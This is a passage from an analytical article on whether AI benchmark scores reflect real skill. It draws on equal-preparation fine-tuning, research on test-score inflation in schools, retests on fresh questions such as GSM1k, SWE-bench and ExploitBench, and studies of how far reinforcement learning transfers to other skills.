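Fine-tuning might have produced this agreement artificially, for instance by making the models more alike. To test this, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of the models could have trained on. When they ranked the base models by this measure before any fine-tuning, the ranking agreed well (0.78) with the benchmark rankings afterwards, so the order reflects something that was present before fine-tuning. For models that developers had tuned to follow instructions, the agreement was only 0.51.

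Much of the agreement comes from large models beating small ones, which few people doubted. Among models with seven to eight billion parameters, tau rose only from 0.19 to 0.28, so two benchmarks still disagreed about the order of more than a third of model pairs. Zhang and colleagues expected lower agreement among models of the same size because they differ less in pretraining computation. But people often choose between models of similar size, and the method helps them much less than the overall figure suggests.

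The choice of benchmarks may also have made the method look a little better than it is. The team left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models, mostly very small ones, didn't improve with fine-tuning. It also left out one whose ranking of the models before fine-tuning ran opposite to the rankings on almost all the others.

### Reasoning models

Many developers now train models to reason with reinforcement learning, and supervised fine-tuning is an awkward way to prepare such models equally. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of worked reasoning. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. This is a serious problem for an evaluator who has to pick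 one collection. It may be less serious with the hundreds of thousands of examples that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used, since a small sample leaves more to chance.

Wang and Heckel replace the training collection with reinforcement learning in two steps:

1. **One solved example.** The model attempts a single problem repeatedly and earns a reward for correct answers. This mainly teaches it what an answer should look like.
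2. **Majority vote.** The model answers each benchmark question 32 times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. The evaluator never uses the official answers to these questions.

The model trains on the test questions, which would normally be a concern. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained several models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

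Wang and Heckel applied the method to a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and to versions of it that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, those versions led the base model by 27 points on average. After equal preparation, the lead nearly disappeared, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned versions. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task.

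Another of their results makes this quite persuasive. A small Llama base model had a published MATH500 score of 0.6%, against 50% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. After the two steps, the base model scored 40.5% and the trained version 46.3%. A model that couldn't do mathematics would hardly reach 40% after seeing the correct answer to one problem, so most of the original gap must have come from something other than mathematical ability, such as the form of the base model's answers.

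The 27 points may still overstate the effect of familiarity. The "before" scores came from different teams' papers and the "after" scores from a single laboratory, so some of the change could reflect different test conditions. Wang and Heckel also limited answers to 3,072 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that reason at length.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made this model by training Qwen on the output of a much stronger model. Wang and Heckel suggest that learning from a stronger model can improve reasoning in a way that practicing the task doesn't. The remaining lead shows that the method can still detect differences between models, which makes its findings of no difference more believable.

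Majority voting rewards agreement whether or not the common answer is right. On a medical diagnosis benchmark, one small model that skipped the solved example learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. The method also doesn't suit programming tasks, because two correct programs may look quite different.

### Objections to equal preparation

Most people use a model as it comes, so they may not care how it would do after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues accept this, and say that equal preparation measures a model's potential and should complement ordinary testing, which remains the right guide to performance on release. LM-Harmony, a public leaderboard that uses their method, compares choosing a model to choosing between a weak student who "crammed for the test" and a stronger one who came unprepared. An employer who offers training would do better with the stronger student, but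 a hospital that installs a model without further training needs to know how it performs now.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model that its developer has already trained heavily. In the study of 56 models, the usual settings lowered the scores of the Qwen 2 family and four other models, so the team retrained them with adjustments a tenth as large. To check whether such damage explained the main result, they gave every newer model whichever of five settings scored best on MMLU, while keeping the older models' settings unchanged. The newer models went from half a point behind the older ones to half a point ahead, which is still no real difference.

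Giving models equal data does not make their total practice equal, because a model that practised before keeps that advantage. The method works only if practice eventually stops helping, so that all models reach the same plateau. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues state this assumption and point out that older models did catch up, which suggests that there was enough data. But gaps remained on MMLU Pro and MATH, which suggests that models can reach a plateau on one test while more practice would still help them on a slightly different one.

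Cost is a smaller problem. For one small model on GSM8K, Wang and Heckel found that supervised preparation made testing 32 times as expensive, while their own method made it 6.6 times as expensive. On cost, Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluators would need fewer benchmarks if rankings agreed more. Another problem is that many benchmarks no longer come with training data, which Zhang and colleagues urge designers to supply.

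Closed models are the hardest case because outsiders can't retrain them without the developer's cooperation. Zhang and colleagues blame the companies and hope that this kind of testing will encourage them to allow fine-tuning. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't help anyone who has to compare closed models now. In the dispute over o3-preview, OpenAI could have trained o1-preview on the same 300 ARC puzzles and published its new score. That would have cost far less than training another o3 without the puzzles. If o1-preview had still scored near 18%, it would have been hard to attribute o3-preview's jump to 75.7% to the puzzles alone.

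## Retesting with new questions

Outsiders can't retrain a closed model, but they can ask it new questions. If its benchmark score reflects the skill the benchmark was meant to measure, the model should do about as well on new questions that test the same skill. Education researchers developed this kind of check for schools, where teachers under pressure to raise scores can often predict what a test will contain. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, quotes a 1951 warning by E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardised achievement tests. Lindquist thought that the behaviour measured by a widely used test tends to become "the real objective of instruction", and that teachers then neglect the wider skill.

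### A school district that changed its test

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) was the first study to detect inflated scores. It examined a large, poor, unnamed American school district. The district published its schools' results, and teachers felt strong pressure to raise them. Until 1986, its third-graders took a commercial multiple-choice test that the study calls Test C, and then the district switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990, the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools, who had no reason to prepare for it.

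The study reports scores as grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is typical of a student in the seventh month of third grade, and each 0.1 is one academic month. In mathematics, the median school score was 4.25 in 1986, the last year of Test C. It fell to 3.7 when Test B replaced Test C, and the published results showed a recovery to 4.3 by 1990. But on Test C, the 1990 median was 3.83, four months lower than in 1986. On newer national norms, which make the two tests more comparable, it was 3.7, six months below the median on Test B. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower.

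The researchers also compared the same students' scores on Test B and on a second test. They did this with three groups of students, using a different second test for each. These are the mathematics results:

| Second test | How it differed from Test B | Students | Test B | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel form of Test B | New questions of the same kind | 136 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Test C | Another commercial multiple-choice test | About 750 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
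| Alternative test | Same content, but with other formats, such as open-ended questions | 707 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

The alternative test had harder types of question, so the researchers adjusted its scores using results from two other districts where Test B did not carry the same stakes. Even after this adjustment, students scored seven months lower on it than on Test B.

Students scored almost as well on the parallel form as on the original. The simplest explanation is that they had learned something that worked on any version of Test B, though much less of it worked on other tests of the same mathematics. It is also possible that several effects cancelled out. Memorised answers and a lack of interest in a test that didn't count would have lowered scores on the parallel form, while the extra practice of taking a second test would have raised them.

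The reading results were less consistent. The median fell by eight months when Test B was introduced and barely recovered. In 1990, students got the same median grade equivalent on both tests. On the alternative reading test, students scored three months lower than on Test B, a smaller gap than in mathematics.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, objects that the district and its tests are unidentified. This is a weakness, because nobody can repeat the study in the same place. But there was a practical reason for the secrecy. Many districts refused to take part, and one withdrew weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified.

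### Kentucky's state test

In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a test called KIRIS and rewarded or punished schools according to their gains on it. The legislature required the test to reflect the framework of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test with low stakes for schools. Koretz therefore considers NAEP an ideal audit test, since a student who had learned what KIRIS covered should also have done better on NAEP.

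After two years, fourth-grade reading scores on Kentucky's state test had risen by about three quarters of a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 77th. Reading scores on NAEP did not rise. In mathematics, gains on the state test were about four times those on NAEP. Koretz and Barron (1999), in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, also found that Kentucky's NAEP gains in mathematics were typical of other states, so even those gains may owe little to the new test. High-school students made large gains on the state test in mathematics and reading, but not on the ACT, a college admissions test. In science, their ACT gains were a fifth as large as their gains on the state test.

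Kentucky's policymakers had hoped to avoid such inflation by using mostly written answers and practical tasks instead of multiple choice. The results suggest that changing the format doesn't solve the problem if teachers can still predict the tasks. Koretz and Barron also found that schools with large gains tended to have larger gaps between their scores on reused and new questions. This suggests that teachers had coached students on earlier tests, though Koretz and Barron considered the evidence more ambiguous than the comparison with NAEP. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers also attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills.

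An audit test can also mislead if the people who take it don't represent the whole group. Education Week (1999) reported a later dispute over a researcher's estimate of how Kentucky students who didn't take the NAEP reading test would have scored. A persistent critic of the state's education policies complained that the estimate compared "apples to oranges".

### Teaching the subject and coaching for the test

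Koretz distinguishes several ways teachers respond to a test. They may spend more time teaching, work harder or find better methods, all of which can improve students' underlying skill. They may also move time from untested topics to tested ones, which he calls reallocation. Or they may coach students on incidental features of the test, such as its question formats or scoring rules.

He describes a test as a collection of elements, each with a weight in the score and a separate weight in the conclusion that people want to draw. In symbols, let $\Delta p_i$ be a student's improvement on element $i$, $w_i$ its weight on the test and $v_i$ its importance to the skill. Then

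$$\Delta\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\,\Delta p_i, \qquad \Delta\text{skill} = \sum_i v_i\,\Delta p_i$$

Suppose mathematics consisted of four equally important topics and the test covered only two of them. A teacher who moved time to the tested topics might raise performance on them by 20 points each and lower it on the others by 10 each. The test score would rise by 20 points, but average performance across all four topics would rise by only 5, since $(20 + 20 - 10 - 10)/4 = 5$. This could happen without any cheating, and the students would be better at the tested topics.

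Koretz told Education Week (2008) that an achievement test resembles a political poll, because both use a small sample to represent something much larger. Even a sample of well-chosen topics stops working well once people have a reason to concentrate on it.

Coached students can answer test questions with even less understanding. Over five years, New York's eighth-grade mathematics tests included 12 questions on one standard about percentages. In 11 of them, students had to work out the product or a new total from a starting amount and a percentage. A student who had drilled those two procedures could answer all 11, but might not know how to find the original price of a coat that cost $60 after a 25% discount, which is $80.

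Learning how ARC writes its grids resembles coaching, while training on a benchmark's favourite kinds of problem resembles reallocation. Koretz allows that coaching may be desirable when a strange format would otherwise hold students back, which is also the best defence of teaching a model to read the grids. Unlike a teacher with fixed class hours, a developer can add computation for lookalike tasks without removing other training. In the example above, performance on the untested topics might then stay the same instead of falling. The skill would rise by 10 points, but the score would still overstate that gain by a factor of two.

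### Three reasons a score can fall

Suppose a model scores 90% on an old benchmark and 70% on a new set of questions about the same skill. There are three main explanations for the gap of 20 points:

- **Memorised items.** The model had seen some of the old questions or their answers.
- **A narrower skill.** The model learned methods that work on the old questions but fail when the wording, format or content changes.
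- **Harder questions.** The new questions would be more difficult for anyone, including a model that had never trained for either test.

In *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, Neal (2013) imagines two entirely new tests, one given to Chicago's fifth-graders in 2011 and the other in 2012. If the scores differ, the children may have changed or one test may have been harder, and we can't tell which from the results alone. Testing agencies deal with this by repeating some questions or by trying new ones on other students first. In many systems, at least 20% of one year's questions come from the previous year's test. But teachers can then drill students on the repeated questions, and students can memorise the answers.

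Comparing several models can help. If $M$ is the effect of memorised items, $N$ the effect of a narrower skill and $D$ the effect of harder questions, a rough formula for model $A$'s gap is

$$\text{gap}_A = M_A + N_A + D$$

If $D$, the drop caused by harder questions, is the same for every model, it cancels out when we subtract one model's drop from another's. For example, if model A falls from 90% to 70% while model B falls from 80% to 75%, A has lost 15 points more than B. Harder questions would not explain those 15 points, but memorisation or narrow skill could. We can estimate $D$ by giving both tests to people who have seen neither. If they scored 85% on the old test and 81% on the new one, about four points of each model's drop would be due to difficulty, leaving 16 points unexplained for A and one for B.

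The weak point is the assumption that harder questions cost every model the same number of points. Item response theory, the standard approach to test design that Neal describes, treats the chance of a right answer as depending on both the test taker and the question. In its simplest version,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - d$$

where $p$ is the chance of a right answer, $a$ the test taker's ability and $d$ the question's difficulty. Increasing $d$ by 1 would lower a 98% score to about 95% but a 60% score to about 36%. A weaker model can therefore lose many more points than a stronger one even if neither has memorised anything. Comparisons work best between models that had similar scores on the old test.

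Human results are also an imperfect baseline for judging whether the new questions are harder. A question with large numbers may be slow for a person but easy for a model, and a picture puzzle may be the reverse. Human results are most useful when the new questions closely resemble the old ones, because the set that is harder for people is then more likely to be harder for models too.

### Fresh versions of grade-school problems

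In 2024, researchers at Scale AI retested language models on GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems written by people and meant to match the difficulty of GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark. People given 15 minutes solved about as many problems from one set as from the other, so harder questions were unlikely to explain a large drop in a model's score. Some model families scored lower on the new problems, by up to about eight points, while the strongest models showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems also tended to have larger drops, which is evidence that memorisation was part of the cause.

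For GSM-Symbolic, researchers at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on average, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The models may have memorised particular problems, but new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. In another version, the researchers added a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, and some scores fell by dozens of points. Memorisation alone doesn't explain that drop well, because the added sentence changes what the model has to do. The models seem more likely to have learned a narrow skill of using every number they are given.

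All these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The methods are still useful because they distinguish between possible explanations for a high score. Testing a model on new problems of matched difficulty mainly reveals memorisation, and adding an irrelevant sentence to a problem tests whether the model can ignore it.

### Replacing SWE-bench Verified

Memorisation is harder to prevent when the questions come from public software projects. SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, consists of 500 tasks taken from problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The reports and the repairs are on the web. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, and AI developers soon used it in most major model announcements.

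In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers stop relying on SWE-bench Verified and use SWE-bench Pro instead. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the older benchmark "increasingly contaminated". The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the remaining tasks explained the slow progress.

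OpenAI examined the 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected working code. OpenAI also compared training on the published solutions to showing students an exam and its answers in advance. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

The percentages imply that about 82 of the 500 tasks had faulty tests. If each of those tests accepted only code very similar to the official repair, a model that had never seen the repairs would score at most about 84%, however well it programmed, which is close to the 80.9% record. Near that limit, the easiest way to score higher might be to remember the official repairs, including details that the problem reports never mention, so a higher score could reflect contamination rather than skill.

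A replacement benchmark's scores are difficult to interpret when it both corrects faulty tests and removes familiar tasks. The corrections should raise the scores of models that write good code, while the removals should lower the scores of models that had memorised the tasks. A new benchmark can also be harder by design. For SWE-bench Pro, introduced in 2025, Scale AI chose longer jobs that often required changes to several files. At launch, the best models solved about 23% of its public tasks, compared with more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified. The difference doesn't measure contamination, because a model that had seen neither benchmark would also have done worse on the longer jobs.

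OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its new flagship model, has a table of coding results that uses other benchmarks in place of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. On DeepSWE, one of the replacements, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra 74.1%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, another replacement, they scored 19.1% and 57.9%. Someone who used only DeepSWE would think the two models were almost equally good at programming, so one replacement is not enough to support a claim about programming in general. The disagreement isn't evidence that Google trained for DeepSWE, because the two benchmarks may emphasise different parts of the work.

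### ExploitBench and three months of new vulnerabilities

The same announcement compares old and new tasks in computer security. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model for this kind of work, had scored 78.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI acknowledged a concern that exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected such results, so it built a new version using 20 serious vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript.

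| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym, another test based on known vulnerabilities | 30.3% | 42.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73 points lower and GPT-6 Astra 61 points lower on the version with new vulnerabilities, where they could not rely on familiar material. Sol's 5.5% on that version is too low, however. OpenAI explains that this version capped each task at 300 turns, a limit that real customers would not face. Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. That makes its drop 67 points, so about six points of the original gap were not caused by the vulnerabilities being new.

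The two tests may also be scored differently. To succeed on the new version, a model must achieve arbitrary code execution, meaning that it gets the target to run code of the attacker's choice. For the older version, OpenAI mentions only working exploits and does not say whether a model can earn partial credit. If it can, a model might get most of the marks for each old vulnerability without achieving arbitrary code execution. The scores would then differ even if the vulnerabilities were equally hard.

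The old and new vulnerabilities probably weren't equally hard. OpenAI warns that some of the new ones may not allow arbitrary code execution under the test's conditions, so even a perfect attacker might score below 100%. If six of the 20 were impossible, for example, the highest possible score would be 70%, and GPT-6 Astra's 39.0% would be more than half of that. GPT-6 Astra also scored around 40% on ExploitGym, where the vulnerabilities were already known, so a score at that level isn't by itself a sign that the model had depended on memory.

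The simple formula from item response theory gives a rough estimate of how much of the drop in scores difficulty could explain. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on the old tasks and 11.5% on the new ones, which correspond to values of 1.30 and −2.04 for $a - d$ (ability minus difficulty). The new tasks would therefore have to be 3.34 units harder to account for the whole drop. GPT-6 Astra's 39.0% on the new tasks corresponds to −0.45. If the tasks were 3.34 units easier, its value would be 2.89, or a score of about 95%, compared with its actual 100% on the old version. A large increase in difficulty could thus explain nearly all of both drops without any memorisation.

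That calculation treats 20 tasks as equally difficult, and it doesn't show that difficulty was the cause. The scores would also fit if both models had similar exposure to the old vulnerabilities, which is possible because both came from OpenAI. Comparing models from several companies would help if some had trained on less security material, but the table has no scores on the new version for other companies' models.

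The sample is also small, at 20 vulnerabilities. Each is worth five percentage points, so scores of 5.5% and 39.0%, which aren't multiples of five, must include repeated attempts or partial credit. Repeated attempts give a better estimate of how a model does on these 20, but they add no new vulnerabilities. If a model solved each vulnerability either every time or never, a score of 39% would have a margin of error of about 21 points. Even so, a drop of 61 points is far too large to come from an unlucky choice of tasks.

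The comparison between the two models is more reliable. GPT-6 Astra led by 21.5 points on the old version and by 27.5 on the new one, even using GPT-5.6 Sol's more favourable score. If its earlier lead had come only from better memory of old vulnerabilities, the lead should have disappeared on the new version. During the evaluation, GPT-6 Astra also found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had previously reported, so at least some of its ability went beyond recalling published accounts.

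To find out how much exposure had raised the old scores, OpenAI could test models on old and new vulnerabilities with the same target software, turn limit and scoring. Security experts who didn't know the models' scores could match the vulnerabilities for difficulty. A capable model whose training data ended before the old vulnerabilities became public would be an even better control. Both sets would be new to it, so the gap between its scores on the two sets would directly estimate the difference in difficulty.

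### When new questions are too similar

Even a perfectly matched set of new questions can miss the effect of targeted training. In the school district, students scored 4.9 in mathematics on Test B and 4.8 on its parallel form. A researcher who had used only the parallel form would have concluded that the scores were sound, because the seven-month gap appeared only on the other tests.

Hidden ARC puzzles are much like a parallel form of the same test for a model that has practised on similar puzzles, since a narrow skill at coloured grids could be enough for a high score. Changing the names and numbers in a mathematics problem would once have exposed a model that remembered particular problems, but it is a weaker test for a model that has practised with thousands of names and numbers. Koretz cites a study in which test takers did better on close variants of a question than on questions with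 similar content but a less familiar presentation. To detect narrow practice, an evaluator has to change more than the surface details that the practice already varied.

Koretz suggests first stating more clearly what people want to conclude from the test. He imagines an employer near Washington who hires people from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia. The three once had different mathematics standards, but the employer would expect the same mathematical competence from all the people hired. Similarly, a company choosing a programming model cares little about the 12 Python projects in SWE-bench Verified unless its own software resembles them.

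The test should vary both the important content and the incidental features. For a programming model, an evaluator might start with new problem reports from the same 12 projects, then move to other Python projects, other programming languages, and finally vague user requests in place of proper reports. If the score falls between the first and second steps, the model may have learned the conventions of those 12 projects. If it falls only at the last step, the model may program well but interpret unclear requests poorly. Each step needs its own difficulty check, since vague requests are harder for human programmers too.

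Koretz notes that new kinds of question are slower and more expensive to write than variations on old ones, and that similar questions make it easier to compare results from year to year. Test designers have therefore had good reasons to keep questions similar, even though teachers exploit the similarity. Benchmark designers face the same temptation, because once they have a template and an automatic checker, another thousand tasks cost almost nothing.

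Neal proposes two separate systems. One would reward teachers and avoid repeated questions and predictable formats, while the other would measure students' progress under low stakes. Similarly, AI developers could compete on public benchmarks while an outside group kept a different test for auditing. The group would have to keep changing its test, because developers could start preparing for any version that mattered to them. The test would also need tasks that training on benchmark-like data hadn't covered, which is why ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3 with hidden games that differ in kind from the public ones.

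## Whether targeted reinforcement learning improves other skills

Retests show how a finished model performs on new questions, but not what its training contributed. To measure that contribution, researchers train a copy of a model on one kind of task, then compare it with the original on tests that the training did not target. If the copy scores higher, the training has transferred to other skills.

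Transfer is near when the tests resemble the training tasks and far when they do not. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, contrast transfer from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay with transfer from shopping to mathematics. They add that much of the published evidence for transfer from reinforcement learning is for near transfer. Disputes about benchmark scores are mostly about far transfer, because nobody doubts that practice on coloured grids helps with other coloured grids.

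*The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) measured transfer at four increasing distances from the training tasks. Reinforcement learning closed 39% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one at the nearest distance, and 14%, 12% and 17% at the next three. Fine-tuning on reference solutions, stopped when the model had learned the training tasks equally well, closed 22% and 3% of the gap at the two nearest distances and lowered scores at the two farthest.

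### Training agents on one kind of work

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from experiments on large models that work as agents. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks. Of these, 1,000 required changing an existing software project and 700 required completing a job at a command line. Hidden checks determined the reward. Code that met 3 of 12 requirements earned 0.25, while code that met all 12 but broke an existing feature earned nothing.

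The model then took six outside benchmarks, none of which shared a task with the training set.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Difference from the training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | Same format |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | Same format, new harness |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% | Larger features to build |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% | Harder tasks, with internet access |
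| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% | A revision of Terminal-Bench 3 |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% | Jobs lasting hours, new harness |

The gains did not shrink as the tests became less like the training, and the score on SWE-Bench Pro, one of the closest tests, rose least. Some of the gains rest on small counts, such as SWE-Marathon, where the model solved five of 20 tasks instead of one. Across all the benchmarks, the gains are very unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of tasks (p < 0.001). But Mehta and colleagues trained the model only once, so they can't say how much the results of another run would differ. They also work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks.

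The researchers think the model improved because it learned to finish its work. Before training, its typical failed attempt at a DeepSWE task already passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. On one task with 20 requirements, it failed 16 of 137 tests because it put two functions in the wrong place. The trained model put them where the specification said. When a model is that close to success, slightly more thorough work can raise its score a lot without any new knowledge of programming. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the scores themselves, because the researchers mainly read attempts at tasks that only the trained model had solved. Those attempts were bound to show improvements, and any new bad habits would have been easier to miss.

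All six benchmarks test programming, but an earlier Surge AI experiment tested transfer from a different kind of work. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B, a 122-billion-parameter model, on 363 tasks that involved spreadsheets, calendars, browsers and files but no software engineering. The model's score rose from 10.0% to 27.5% on 40 hidden tasks of the same kind. On SWE-Bench Pro, its score rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, a gain about a third as large, and on Terminal-Bench 2 it rose from 44.9% to 47.7%.

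The model also programmed differently after training. It ran formal tests in 73% of its SWE-Bench Pro attempts, up from 37.5%, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. Some of these habits may have come from an earlier stage, when the team fine-tuned the model on 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. The experiment did not separate the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

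DeepSeek reported an ablation in which reinforcement learning on synthetic agent tasks alone substantially improved the model's results on three outside agent benchmarks (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025).

### Smaller agents in unfamiliar environments

Experiments with smaller models found much less transfer to dissimilar tasks. Xi, Guo and colleagues (*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five text environments at a time, then tested them in all five. The environments were a shopping site, a search tool, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world called BabyAI.

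Transfer was strong within an environment but weak across environments. Training the larger model on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. The smaller model gained an average of 51 points where it had trained and 3.3 points elsewhere, and the larger model gained 41 and 3.4 points.

Some of the individual effects behind those averages were large. Training with the search tool raised the larger model's shopping score by 18 points, apparently because the model had learned to write better queries. Training in BabyAI lowered the same score from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model had come to depend on that list.

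Liu and colleagues, at Meta, trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters in four similar environments. In their early experiments, scores in unseen environments fell while scores in the training environment rose. Surface resemblance between environments did not reliably predict transfer. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared the model better for a simulated science laboratory than training in a simulated household did, although the household and the laboratory involve similar manipulations. They found that environments transferred better when they gave the model more information to process and required longer plans. Adding irrelevant details to the descriptions also improved transfer.

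Training with one harness can also produce narrow skills. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small Qwen model trained with a single harness averaged between 29% and 36%, depending on the harness, when tested in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for coding agents. Training with many harnesses raised the average to 37%. The choice of single harness therefore made more difference than switching from the best single harness to many.

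Differences in the tasks may explain the gap between the large and small experiments better than model size does. Office work and programming both involve reading a specification, handling files and checking the result, whereas each of the small environments has its own commands and feedback. Xi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model also transferred no better than their 3-billion-parameter one. But none of these studies varied model size over a wide range while keeping the tasks the same, so the cause of the gap is still an open question.

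### An index of transfer

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, proposed a way to put transfer into one number. For a group $g$ of benchmarks, they calculate the average relative gain over the original model:

$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b \in B_g} \frac{R_b^{\text{trained}} - R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}}$$

Here $B_g$ is the set of benchmarks in the group and $R_b$ is the score on benchmark $b$. The transfer index for a model trained on mathematics divides the gain on another group by the gain on mathematics:

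$$TI_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

An index of 100 would mean that the other group improved as much as mathematics in relative terms, and a negative index means that the other group got worse.

Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone. The table shows its scores on four mathematics benchmarks and four that need little reasoning. The second group tests conversation (CoQA), common sense about time (MC-TACO), following instructions (IFEval) and spotting invented facts (HaluEval).

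| Benchmark | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 328% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 309% |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 21% |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 182% |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 9% |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 1% |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 14% |

The average gain is 175.9% for mathematics and 51.6% for the other four, so

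$$TI_{\text{non}} = 100 \times \frac{0.516}{1.759} \approx 29.3$$

Most of this apparent far transfer comes from CoQA, where the original model scored only 10. Without CoQA, the index would be 4.6. Relative gains exaggerate improvements from a low starting score, and the original model may have scored low only because it answered in the wrong format.

The starting scores can also depend on who measures them. Huan and colleagues recorded 10.7 for the original model on ACPBench, a planning benchmark, and 65.4 after training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the same original model and got 54.3. Replacing 10.7 with 54.3 would lower the average relative gain on Huan and colleagues' other reasoning tests from 148% to about 25%.

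Dividing by the mathematics gain can also make the index misleading, so readers should check the separate scores before trusting it. Huan and colleagues also fine-tuned two copies on a stronger model's solutions, one on solutions with long reasoning and the other on solutions without it. The first copy lost an average of 65% on the four non-reasoning tests, and the second lost 45%. Yet the first copy had the better index, −41 compared with −250, because the second had gained so little in mathematics.

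### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The separate scores still support Huan and colleagues' main finding that reinforcement learning did less damage than fine-tuning. The average on the four non-reasoning tests was 45.7 for the original model, 53.2 after reinforcement learning, and 21.1 after fine-tuning with long reasoning. In their survey of more than 20 open models, those trained with reinforcement learning also transferred better.

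Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) changed the rules between training and testing in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In their navigation task, for example, a model learned to give compass directions, such as "north", and then had to give relative ones, such as "left". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rule from about 81% to 92%, while fine-tuning lowered it to about 1% because the model had learned the training rule too literally to adapt. Some fine-tuning was still useful before reinforcement learning, because it stabilised the form of the model's answers enough for reinforcement learning to work.

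Both results are stronger evidence about how training methods compare than about whether reinforcement learning reliably improves other skills. Cheng, Huang and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on Huan and colleagues' 48,000 problems with two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B. The two models' results on tests outside mathematics often moved in opposite directions.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
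|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| CoQA (conversation) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

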